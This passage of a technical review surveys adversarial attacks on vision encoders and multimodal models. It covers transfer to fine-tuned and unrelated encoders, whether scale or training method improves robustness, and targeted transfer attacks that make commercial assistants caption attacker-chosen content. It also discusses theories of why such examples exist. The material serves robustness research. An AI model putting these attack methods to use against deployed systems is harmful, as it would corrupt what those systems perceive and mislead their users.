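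The choice of loss made a large difference. When Hu and colleagues attacked the same layers with the same 8/255 budget but maximised straight-line distance, SAN still scored 34.3. They suggest that the direction of CLIP's features carries more meaning than their length, because CLIP is trained to compare images and text by cosine similarity. Their loss had a smaller advantage on encoders trained for classification, which supports this explanation.

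### The same encoder after fine-tuning

When engineers fine-tune an encoder, its weights no longer match the copy that the attacker has downloaded. How much this protects the encoder depends on how much the weights change. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned three encoders on ImageNet, then attacked them with adversarial images computed on the original versions.

They tried full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which keeps the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to some of them. The corrections had rank 8 and applied to two of the matrices that compute attention in each layer. For a 768 × 768 matrix, such a correction has 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288 trainable values, compared with 589,824 fixed weights in the matrix itself.

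The table shows accuracy under attack, in per cent, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Encoder | Attack | No tuning | Low-rank tuning | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Encoder-level | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | Encoder-level | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | Encoder-level | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| DINOv2 | Task-specific | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| MAE | Task-specific | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MSN | Task-specific | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

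Low-rank tuning hardly protects the model, but full tuning defeats most of these attacks. The fully tuned DINOv2 was still 92.4% accurate under the encoder-level attack, so the attack lowered its accuracy by at most 7.6 points. Task-specific attacks kept more of their effect on the fully tuned MAE and MSN, perhaps because the tuned models and the original heads had learned the same classification task.

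Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Task Gap*, found similarly weak transfer between CLIP and DenseCLIP, an object detector fine-tuned from CLIP's weights. Ten steps of PGD on CLIP cut the share of images for which it ranked the right caption first from 46.2% to 0.1%, but the same images lowered the detector's score only from 24.0 to 20.3. An attack on the detector cut its score to zero but lowered CLIP's share only to 42.1%. Liu and colleagues write that attacks built on detailed tasks such as detection often transfer better than attacks built on CLIP's usual tasks. In this comparison, the attack built on CLIP transferred better, causing a relative loss of 15% in the detector, while the attack built on the detector caused a relative loss of 9% in CLIP.

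Adding the two models' losses together again reduced the detector's score to zero, but CLIP still got 39.1% of the retrievals right. An ensemble attack can therefore fail even on a model it was built on. Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to conflicting gradients, with the detector's dominating. They got around the conflict by attacking the models in turn, with a budget of 6/255 for the detector and then 2/255 for CLIP, which brought the detector's score down to 5.1 and retrieval to 0.24%. Since this attack used both models' weights, it is a white-box attack on both, and we can't tell from it how well it would work on an unseen third model.

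### A different encoder

Transfer between separately trained encoders is much less predictable. Pulfer and colleagues computed attacks on each of 18 encoders and tried them on the others. Transfer was rare, and they found no pattern that explained where it occurred. DINO and MSN were the most susceptible. Attacks transferred more often between models of different sizes in the same family than between families, but still not reliably.

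Hu and colleagues' results look far worse for the defender. Their attack on CLIP's ViT-B encoder lowered the performance of more than 20 systems across segmentation, object detection, captioning and question answering, including systems that use other versions of CLIP. It cut the caption score (CIDEr) of LLaVA, which uses the larger ViT-L encoder, from 106.9 to 57.0. The score of FC-CLIP, a segmentation system with a convolutional CLIP encoder, fell from 57.0 to 24.8 mIoU. An attack on a similar convolutional encoder reduced FC-CLIP's score to 0.9.

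A surrogate with the same design as the target doesn't always give the strongest attack, though. Two of the segmentation systems use ViT-B, yet attacks built on the convolutional surrogate lowered their scores slightly more than attacks built on the ViT-B one. One fell to 6.3 mIoU instead of 8.3, and the other to 7.6 instead of 9.1.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* directly compares surrogates, with LLaVA as the target and captioning as the task. An attack succeeds if another multimodal model judges that the resulting caption no longer fits the original image.

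| Surrogate | Relation to LLaVA's encoder | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Same encoder type | 55.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Smaller CLIP model | 36.6 |
| SigLIP | Also trained on images and text | 34.2 |
| DINOv2 | Trained on images alone | 19.6 |

The attack succeeds less often as the surrogate becomes less like the target's encoder. With the CLIP ViT-L/14 surrogate, however, it succeeded on 99.8% of images against OpenFlamingo, which also uses a ViT-L/14 from CLIP, but only 55.4% against LLaVA. The difference must come from the rest of the system or the precise version of the encoder.

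The same paper attributes failed transfer partly to models relying on different parts of an image. It takes the 20% of patches that matter most to each model and divides the area the two sets share by their combined area. This ratio is 0.112 for LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L. Two random selections of that size would give about 0.111, so knowing which patches matter to the encoder barely helps an attacker guess which ones matter to LLaVA. The ratio is higher, at 0.223, for regions that match a written description of the image.

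The attack therefore has a captioning model describe the image, uses CLIP to find the regions that match the description, and allows larger changes there. Its limit of 8/255 is an average over the image, so pixels in those regions can change by more, while rival attacks must keep every pixel within 8/255. This gives it an advantage unrelated to finding better directions. With an equal limit for every pixel, its success rate on LLaVA drops from 55.4% to 48.8%, compared with 46.0% for the strongest rival. On Qwen2.5-VL, another multimodal model, it drops from 39.0% to 31.2%, slightly below the rival's 31.4%.

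### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in attack strength. Pulfer and colleagues used plain PGD for their main tests, with an average distortion of about 2.5 brightness levels. In a smaller experiment, they raised the distortion to about 6.4 levels and tried stronger methods, with the encoder iBOT as the surrogate. The table gives the accuracy of three other encoders under these encoder-level attacks.

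| Attack on iBOT | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.5 |
| PGD | 75.1 | 49.5 | 85.5 |
| Momentum | 50.5 | 38.3 | 80.0 |
| SIA | 17.9 | 13.5 | 39.2 |

At the larger distortion, DINOv2 lost only five points under PGD but 51 under SIA. A test with PGD alone would have made DINOv2 look almost immune to attacks built on iBOT. Hu and colleagues' attack was also stronger than plain PGD on the output, with 250 steps, random resizing and a loss that covers every layer.

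Shared pre-training helps the attacker as well. Hu and colleagues repeated their attack using surrogates with the same design as their CLIP encoders but trained for classification, and it transferred much less. This fits the LLaVA table, where surrogates trained on images and text beat DINOv2. Most of the encoders in Pulfer and colleagues' study learned from images alone, by various methods, so they had less in common with one another than the systems built on CLIP do.

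Still, an attack can transfer between models trained by different methods. Wang and colleagues tested DSVA, which trains a separate network to produce changes that disturb the features of both DINO and MAE. With a budget of 16/255, the altered images fooled VGG-16 on 90.3% of attempts and the vision transformer on 56.3%. DINO and MAE learned from ImageNet, whose categories these classifiers predict, so shared training images may have helped the attack transfer.

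How well an attack transfers also depends on the task. On average, the question-answering systems in Hu and colleagues' study kept 67% of their clean accuracy, probably helped by guessing, as PaliGemma was. Object detectors lost far more. Under the best attack, they kept 29% of their clean score on classes with labelled training examples and 14% on classes without them, where they had to rely on what CLIP had learned.

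These differences limit what an engineer can conclude from the fine-tuning results. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the fully tuned encoders with PGD at the smaller distortion, and Liu and colleagues found little transfer to DenseCLIP using ten steps of PGD on CLIP's output. Neither test used SIA or Hu and colleagues' attack on every layer. Full tuning stops simple attacks computed on the public weights, but it could protect much less against stronger transfer attacks.

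## Do larger and better-trained encoders resist attacks better?

Encoders have become much better on unattacked images. Siméoni and colleagues tested the largest public versions of several frozen encoders, training a linear head for each task. The table includes Perception Encoder, which was trained on images paired with text, as SigLIP 2 was.

| Test | DINOv2 | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder | DINOv3 |
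|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ImageNet (accuracy, %) | 87.3 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Classification, ObjectNet (accuracy, %) | 66.4 | 78.6 | 80.2 | 79.0 |
| Segmentation, ADE20k (mIoU) | 49.5 | 42.7 | 38.9 | 55.9 |
| Depth, NYU Depth (RMSE; lower is better) | 0.372 | 0.494 | 0.590 | 0.309 |
| Corrupted images, ImageNet-C (error; lower is better) | 24.1 | 30.0 | 22.7 | 19.6 |

DINOv3 improves on DINOv2 in every row. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the error rate fell from 33.6% to 21.0%. The two text-trained encoders are slightly ahead on ImageNet but worse than DINOv2 at estimating depth, so which encoder is better depends on the task.

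The last row covers image damage such as noise and blur. DINOv3 also classified 86.9% of ImageNet-A images correctly, compared with 81.7% for DINOv2. The "A" stands for "adversarial", but the images are natural photographs that researchers selected because they are hard to classify. Nobody altered them to defeat a particular encoder, so good results on this benchmark are weak evidence of resistance to attacks like PGD.

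### Average damage and worst-case damage

Two formulas capture the difference between resisting accidental damage and resisting an attacker. A test with corrupted images measures how often a system is right when the changes come from a fixed source *D*, such as random noise:

$$A_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim D}\; \mathbf{1}\big[g(f(x+\delta)) = y\big]$$

Robust accuracy counts an image only if the system is right for every change within the budget:

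$$A_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbf{1}\big[g(f(x+\delta)) = y\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single harmful change makes the minimum 0. Suppose one in a million permitted changes to each image fools a classifier. If *D* is uniform over the permitted changes, average accuracy is 99.9999% and worst-case accuracy is zero. Worst-case accuracy would still be zero if training made the harmful changes a thousand times rarer.

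Real encoders behave much like this. Pulfer and colleagues tested a classifier built on the smallest DINOv2 model on photographs altered with common image edits, and compared the results with those of an optimised attack.

| Change to the image | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 96.3 |
| JPEG compression at quality 50 | 95.8 |
| Brightness doubled | 95.3 |
| Blur | 94.5 |
| Rotation by 90° | 88.5 |
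| Shrinking to 98 × 98 pixels | 88.5 |
| Task-specific attack | 0.0 |

The attack reduces accuracy to zero, while doubling the brightness lowers it by only one point, even though doubling the brightness changes most pixels far more. The attack's average distortion is only about 2.5 brightness levels. Segmentation scores are also much higher after JPEG compression (81.2 mIoU) than after an attack (11.8 mIoU).

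Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, used encoders' gradients to predict how far each image's embedding would move after a very small change to the image. In encoders including DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP 2, the predicted movement was about 130 to 220 times larger along the most sensitive direction than along a random one. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 150,528 values, so if an encoder were sensitive along only one direction, the ratio would be √150,528, or about 388. Ratios of 130 to 220 correspond to sensitivity concentrated in the equivalent of about three to nine directions.

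The ratio applies only to tiny changes. For at least 90% of the images, the prediction was already off by more than 10% at a tenth of a brightness level along the most sensitive direction, and the embedding moved less than predicted. We therefore can't estimate the effect of an attack at 8/255 by multiplying the effect of random noise by 200. These results also don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

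### Larger models cope better with ordinary changes

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They tested six kinds of change: random shifts in colour, contrast or brightness; two families of semi-transparent geometric masks; manipulations with objects from the COCO dataset; the ImageNet-C corruptions; and artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes.

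They call these changes black-box attacks, but they did not use gradients to optimise any of them against a model, and they set no limit on how far a pixel value could move. Their results therefore cover ordinary changes, and they leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

Their attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. It fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Larger models usually have more training data, though, so each figure includes some of the other's effect. Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both factors together:

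$$\text{success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images adds about 13 points in the data-only fit but only about 2 points in the joint fit.

The largest DINOv2 model, DINOv2-G, resisted attacks best, with an attack success rate of 10.3%. The joint formula predicts about 20% for a model of its size and training data, and Zimmerli and colleagues attribute the difference to the careful selection of DINOv2's training images. Two SigLIP models came close to DINOv2-G but used roughly 155 times as much data, and most CLIP models did worse than the amount of their training data would suggest. Careful image selection is a plausible explanation, but the 36 models also differ in architecture and training method, and comparing finished models can't separate these influences.

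Six people also sorted images with one of the geometric masks into ten classes, seeing 25 images at each of several mask strengths. Their average accuracy was above 93% at every strength, which shows that the masked images were still recognisable, although an average from six people is rough. At the highest strength, even the best models misclassified about 13% of images that people recognised. The models closest to human performance were a mid-sized DINOv2 and a ResNet-50 that Zimmerli and colleagues had fine-tuned on masked images. The benefit of fine-tuning on masks carried over to new mask shapes but not to new colours.

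Newer video encoders also keep more of their accuracy under most ordinary corruptions. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, a 2026 evaluation, tested three versions of V-JEPA, a family of encoders that learn by predicting the embeddings of missing parts of a video. Clean accuracy on action recognition rose from 64.3% for V-JEPA 1 to 74.7% for V-JEPA 2 and 79.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Under five types of corruption, they kept 93.1%, 93.9% and 97.2% of their clean accuracy, respectively. A sixth type, elastic distortion, which warps the picture, lowered the accuracy of all three so much that including it removes the newest version's advantage. Another encoder, VideoPrism, kept only 70.4% of its accuracy under the same five corruptions although its embeddings changed the least of all, so a stable embedding does not guarantee a stable answer even without an attacker.

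### Optimised attacks on larger models

The results are quite different once the attacker optimises the change. Pulfer and colleagues ran their encoder-level attack on all four sizes of DINOv2 and tested the models on retrieving pictures of Oxford buildings. The table gives mean average precision before and after the attack.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Easy queries | Medium queries | Hard queries |
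|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 21 | 82.1 → 0.6 | 67.3 → 1.1 | 41.4 → 0.5 |
| DINOv2-B | 85 | 85.7 → 1.6 | 71.7 → 2.0 | 49.4 → 0.8 |
| DINOv2-L | 303 | 87.9 → 1.0 | 74.4 → 1.9 | 53.1 → 1.3 |
| DINOv2-G | 1,136 | 85.2 → 7.4 | 72.9 → 7.5 | 52.3 → 4.2 |

DINOv2-G resists attacks slightly better than the other models at every level of difficulty, but it still loses 91% of its score on easy queries, which makes the system useless for retrieval. DINOv2-G also did best against Zimmerli and colleagues' masks and colour shifts.

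The gain probably isn't a trend. Between DINOv2-S and DINOv2-L, the number of parameters grows 14-fold, but the attacked score on easy queries rises by only 0.4 points. Almost all of the improvement comes from a single model, the largest one. It was also trained differently from the smaller versions, which DINOv2's developers trained to reproduce its outputs. The improvement could come from this difference in training instead of size.

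The attack could also be part of the explanation. If 50 steps of plain PGD find a harmful change less easily on the largest model, a longer search might remove the gap.

*Dithering Defense* repeats the retrieval test on the three smaller models with a budget of 3/255. Under PGD, all three scored 0.46 on easy queries, which looks like the lowest possible score here. Under SIA, the score rose with size from 0.63 to 0.87 and 1.56, but SIA is built for transfer and was the weaker attack in this white-box test. The paper omits DINOv2-G, so it can't confirm the jump at that size.

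On other tasks, DINOv2-B, the second-smallest model, was no safer than DINOv2-S, the smallest. Pulfer and colleagues' patch-token attack reduced DINOv2-B to 0.0% classification accuracy and a segmentation score of 7.5 mIoU, both lower than for DINOv2-S. The class-token attack left DINOv2-B with slightly higher scores than DINOv2-S, at 11.8% and 23.5 mIoU. But the result for the stronger patch-token attack matters more, because an attacker can choose which tokens to target.

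Pulfer and colleagues tested 18 encoders and found that encoder-level attacks worked better against smaller models, which they suggest is because smaller models have shorter embeddings. But they compared the models by relative efficiency, which measures how well an attack that ignores the head works relative to one that uses it. A large model can score lower just because ignoring the head weakens the attack more, and it may still be vulnerable to an attack that uses the head.

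*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports zero-shot accuracy for two undefended CLIP models under an attack with a much smaller perturbation budget. The attack runs ten steps of PGD and can change each pixel value by at most one brightness level (1/255).

| Datasets | CLIP-B/32, clean → attacked (%) | CLIP-L/14, clean → attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.7 → 4.0 | 83.7 → 4.0 |
| Fine-grained classes | 71.8 → 0.3 | 84.2 → 0.3 |
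| Scenes | 38.8 → 0.4 | 45.3 → 0.2 |
| Specialised domains | 35.9 → 6.6 | 46.8 → 0.3 |

In every row of the table, the larger CLIP model is more accurate on clean images but no more accurate under attack. On the specialised domains, its accuracy under attack is clearly lower than the smaller model's. The table gives no evidence that the larger model resists attacks better, but the models also differ in patch size, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of parameters. Neither model was trained on attacked images, and scaling may work differently for models that were.

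### Does the training method matter?

Besides making encoders larger, developers have moved from training on labelled images to self-supervised learning, which needs no labels and is used to train the DINO family. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised models with one supervised model. Most of the comparison uses ResNet-50, which keeps architecture and size the same. The table shows six of the eight models, all with frozen encoders. "Drop" is the percentage of its clean score that a model lost, averaged over many attacks.

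| Training method | ImageNet accuracy, clean → attacked (%) | ImageNet drop | Drop on other classification datasets | Segmentation drop | Person detection drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 → 40.5 | 46 | 51 | 74 | 79 |
| BYOL | 74.6 → 38.9 | 48 | 55 | 75 | 80 |
| VICReg | 71.3 → 37.0 | 48 | 54 | 74 | 84 |
| DINO | 75.3 → 34.2 | 55 | 57 | 76 | 75 |
| Supervised | 76.1 → 34.5 | 55 | 60 | 78 | 79 |
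| SwAV | 75.3 → 32.6 | 57 | 60 | 75 | 76 |

In Çağatan and colleagues' ImageNet results, some self-supervised models are more robust than the supervised model, but DINO only ties with it and SwAV does worse. Their table therefore doesn't support their conclusion that self-supervised models are consistently more robust. The advantage nearly vanishes in segmentation and has no clear pattern in person detection, where VICReg loses more than the supervised model does. Fine-tuning the whole network instead of freezing it also narrows the gap considerably on classification.

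The attacked scores look high next to the near-zero results above because they are averages, not worst cases. They include universal perturbations, where the attacker applies one change to every image. These are usually weaker than changes computed for each image. MoCoV3 lost 38% of its accuracy to universal perturbations and 54% to per-image attacks, while DINO lost 64% to per-image attacks. A model can therefore score well on this average by resisting the weaker attacks.

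The MoCo series shows that changes in training can affect robustness. Under attack, the first version lost 71% of its accuracy, the second 52% and the third 46%. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the first improvement mainly to an extra non-linear layer during training, and the second to a further prediction layer and larger batches. Longer training made little difference or helped slightly. Replacing the ResNet with a vision transformer made DINO more robust but MoCoV3 less robust. DINOv2 was not consistently strong or weak.

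The best evidence that DINOv2 resists attacks better comes from detectors of AI-generated images. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) trained small heads on frozen encoders to separate real photographs from generated ones, then attacked the detectors with white-box PGD at 8/255. The attack succeeded on every image for CLIP and for Swin, a vision transformer trained on labelled images, but on 62% for DINOv2. Musso and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's training gives it a smoother loss, without the sharp gradients that PGD exploits.

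However, the attack had only 14 steps, and Pulfer and colleagues cut a DINOv2 classifier's accuracy to 0.0% with 50. More steps might not have the same effect on the detector, because the tasks differ, but Musso and colleagues' result can't rule out that they would. The attack also reduced the detector's AUC from 0.83 to 0.32, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random fake image a higher "fake" score than a random real one.

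*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compares only two open multimodal models, LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, on questions about images under PGD attacks. Higher clean accuracy wasn't protective between these two either, since the model that started with more accuracy lost more of it.

### The newest encoders

A short search of the research literature by model name found no white-box attack tests of the most capable open encoders: DINOv3, SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and V-JEPA 2. Such tests may exist under other titles, but for now there is no basis for claiming that DINOv3 is harder or easier to attack than DINOv2. DINOv3's better score on corrupted images doesn't settle the question, since DINOv2 also handles ordinary corruption well.

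The missing test would take little compute compared with training the models. DINOv3 comes in sizes from 21 million to 6.7 billion parameters, about a 300-fold range, whereas DINOv2's range is about 50-fold. Running one strong attack on all the DINOv3 models would show whether the small gain at DINOv2-G continues. As with DINOv2, the smaller versions learned from the largest, so the test still couldn't separate the effect of size from that of training procedure.

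*Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) provides some indirect evidence by attacking LeWorldModel, which belongs to the same broad family as V-JEPA 2. LeWorldModel plans actions by comparing the embedding of a predicted future with that of a goal picture. Changing only the goal picture, by at most 4/255, cut its success rate at a block-pushing task from 87% to 32%, so predicting embeddings during training doesn't in itself prevent such attacks. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) attacks video understanding models by altering the textures of physical objects, but its results aren't comparable because the textures are seen from many angles, whereas the goal-picture attack makes a bounded change to a file.

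### Closed commercial models

Outsiders can attack commercial multimodal models only through transfer or queries. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested transfer attacks on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Their targeted attack alters a source image so that five surrogate encoders, including three CLIP models and a DINOv2, embed it similarly to a different target image. The perturbation budget is 16/255, twice the usual.

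The paper contributes a better starting point for an existing attack called PRAFAttack. A small network trained on about 50,000 image pairs produces an initial change to the image in four passes, and PRAFAttack refines it over 300 steps. The victim model then writes short captions for the altered image and the target image, and another language model rates the similarity of the captions from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the rating is at least 0.5. The table gives success rates in per cent, each over 1,000 image pairs.

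| Victim | ImageNet, random start | ImageNet, learned start | ObjectNet, learned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.9 | 36.8 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5 | 50.7 | 36.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 49.6 |
| Six open models, average | 72.6 | 76.2 | 59.6 |

Even the most resistant of the three models described the attacker's chosen content in more than a third of the ImageNet cases. The attacker had no access to the model's weights and didn't use its answers to improve the images. These rates are high for a targeted transfer attack.

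All nine victim models received the same altered images, but the results differed widely between companies' models, and the reason is unknown. The encoders, image resizing and any filtering before the encoder could all contribute. The scoring could too, because a model that writes more specific captions may give the judge more reasons to call two captions different. Shahgir and colleagues switched reasoning off or set it to low effort, so the rates may not hold at higher effort.

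Qwen3-VL was the most vulnerable of the nine, at 84.0% on ImageNet with the learned start. Its encoder comes from the SigLIP line, and none of the five surrogates does. An attacker evidently doesn't need a surrogate closely related to the target's encoder when several different surrogates are available and the perturbation budget is large. With three surrogates and a random start, PRAFAttack's success rate on the open models fell from 61.6% at a budget of 16/255 to 22.5% at 8/255.

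These results cover one model from each company, so they can't show whether commercial models are becoming more resistant. The title of a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues reports a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. A fall from that rate to 37% between generations of GPT would be evidence of greater resistance only if the attack, images and scoring were the same. A later version of Li and colleagues' attack, with three surrogates, succeeded only 50.5% of the time against the six open models in Shahgir and colleagues' tests. Measuring a trend would require sending the same altered images to successive models from one company and scoring them in the same way, and a short literature search turned up no such series.

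## Why does better training leave the weakness in place?

Researchers disagree about what causes adversarial examples. If the cause is the number of pixels in an image, there is no reason to expect a larger encoder to be safer. If it is a shortage of parameters or data, a large enough encoder could be safer, provided that its developers train it to resist attacks.

### Many small changes that add up

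Goodfellow and colleagues blamed near-linear behaviour. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by

$$\varepsilon \, m \, n$$

where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the average size of a weight.

For a 224 × 224 colour image, *n* is 150,528. Suppose every weight is +0.001 or −0.001 and the budget is 8/255. An aligned change moves the score by 150,528 × 8/255 × 0.001, or about 4.7. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical change is √150,528 × 8/255 × 0.001, or about 0.012. A 3-point lead for the right class would therefore survive random noise of this size but not the aligned change.

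The one-step attack is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under attack. They argued that deep networks have the same weakness because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier.

Later measurements contradict the strict version of this account. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of these regions, more than a path in a random direction does. Szymkowiak and colleagues' finding that linear predictions fail at a tenth of a brightness level supports the same conclusion. But thousands of small contributions can also add up in a curved function, so these results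 are stronger evidence against linearity than against accumulation.

The number of inputs can't be the whole explanation either. Suppose we enlarge an image by copying each pixel into four and divide each weight by four. The model now has four times as many inputs, but its score and the largest possible change to that score are the same as before. More pixels make a model more fragile only if its weights don't shrink to match. In practice they may not, since *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence that vulnerability grows with the number of inputs.

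This account gives no reason to expect extra parameters or training images to help, which fits the near-zero scores of both CLIP models and the similar results from DINOv2-S to DINOv2-L. The account also implies that higher-resolution images could make an encoder easier to attack.

### Is every image close to every class?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They consider all the images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence, and estimate how many independent directions those images vary in. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images with 3,072 values each, photographs of one class vary in about 10 directions. The images that a standard network confidently assigns to that class vary in about 3,060. A set that extends in nearly all directions passes close to every image,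 so an attacker can reach it by changing any image slightly.

CLIP shows the same pattern, despite its much larger training set. Salvatore and colleagues used a cut-off for similarity between image and text instead of confidence, and found that the set of images that passed it had more than 135,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. The result was the same when they replaced the class description with a string of random letters. Across 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the sets of accepted images had fewer dimensions in the more robust networks, but still about 250 in the most robust one.

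This correlation is weaker evidence of causation than it looks. Salvatore and colleagues collect their sample images by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence is high. A small change to the noise is enough for a fragile network, so its samples stay nearly as varied as the noise. The measured dimension is therefore partly a measure of the fragility it is supposed to explain.

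Unlike explanations based on what networks learn, geometry can also account for weakness in untrained networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers networks with random weights, whose weakness can't come from patterns in training data.

### Patterns that are fragile but predictive

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks exploit real information in the images. They call any function *f* that turns an image into a number a feature. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change:

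$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\big[\min_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The shape of a dog's ears might meet both, while a faint texture that people can't see might meet only the first. Training a classifier for accuracy doesn't favour the ear shape over the texture.

Their main experiment tests whether such features exist.

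1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
3. Alter the image slightly until the classifier answers "cat", then label it "cat". To a person it is a mislabelled dog.
4. Train a new network only on images altered and relabelled in this way.
5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The table gives the new network's accuracy in per cent. Restricted ImageNet is a simplified version of ImageNet.

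| Labels used in training | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| New class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| New class fixed for each old class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the most convincing because, if every dog image is labelled "cat", a network that learned from the visible animal would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. An accuracy of 43.7% with ten classes means that the tiny changes carried information about real cats. In the random version, a little visible information about the new class can also leak into the images, but Gabriel Goh's follow-up found that this accounts for only a small part of the accuracy.

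If fragile patterns do predict the label, a better learner should find more of them, and more photographs of the same kind will only give it more evidence that they work. Ordinary scaling should therefore leave the weakness in place, as it has. Networks trained on similar images should also learn similar patterns, which explains why adversarial examples made for one model can fool another. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on relabelled images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original classifier.

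#### Do the patterns matter to encoders trained without labels?

The relabelling experiment used supervised classifiers, whereas DINO encoders learn without labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built training images that carried mainly the fragile patterns used by a supervised classifier. They trained four kinds of model on these images and added linear heads. On Tiny-ImageNet, the supervised model reached 65% of the accuracy it had when trained on normal images. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, reached 14%, and SimCLR, which learns to match altered copies of the same image, reached 7%. With images that carried only robust features, these three models reached 78% to 88%.

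Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They found that attacks transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between training methods, even with the same architecture. However, they used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong white-box attacks that isn't designed for transfer. DSVA was trained on DINO and MAE and still succeeded against supervised classifiers, which suggests that better transfer attacks can work across training methods.

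Self-supervised encoders are still vulnerable. Kowalczuk and colleagues reduced the accuracy of classifiers built on two sizes of DINOv2 to 0.00 on three datasets. Such encoders may have fragile patterns of their own, because the patterns that Li and colleagues extracted from their three self-supervised models were also of little use to other training methods.

Li and colleagues also challenged a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had built images containing only the features of a robust classifier and found that ordinary training on them produced a fairly robust network. When Li and colleagues repeated this using AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255, the best-known version of the experiment showed less robustness than before, and the least robust of the four training methods gave 0.23% accuracy under attack. Removing fragile patterns from the data may therefore not be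 enough to make a network robust.

More recent work suggests that non-robust features can be useful, but that they can also mislead models and don't account for every attack. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, trained face classifiers to rely on non-robust features so that attackers could not reconstruct faces from the model. These classifiers were more accurate than those with rival privacy defences, so the features are useful under supervision. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that they are useful in medical images too. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered photographs on which such features mislead standard models and robust models do better. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use these features from "adversarial bugs" that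 don't. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that both kinds exist.

### Too little data or too few parameters

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the training algorithm or type of model. Their proof assumes a simplified setting in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that when the attacker can change every input value by a fixed amount, robust learning needs more examples by a factor of at least the order of √*d*, where *d* is the number of input values. For our 150,528 values, √*d* is about 388, although the theorem leaves out constants.

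A classifier trained on few examples has noisy weights. On ordinary images, the errors in those weights mostly cancel, like the random signs in the linear example, but an attacker can alter an image so that they all add up.

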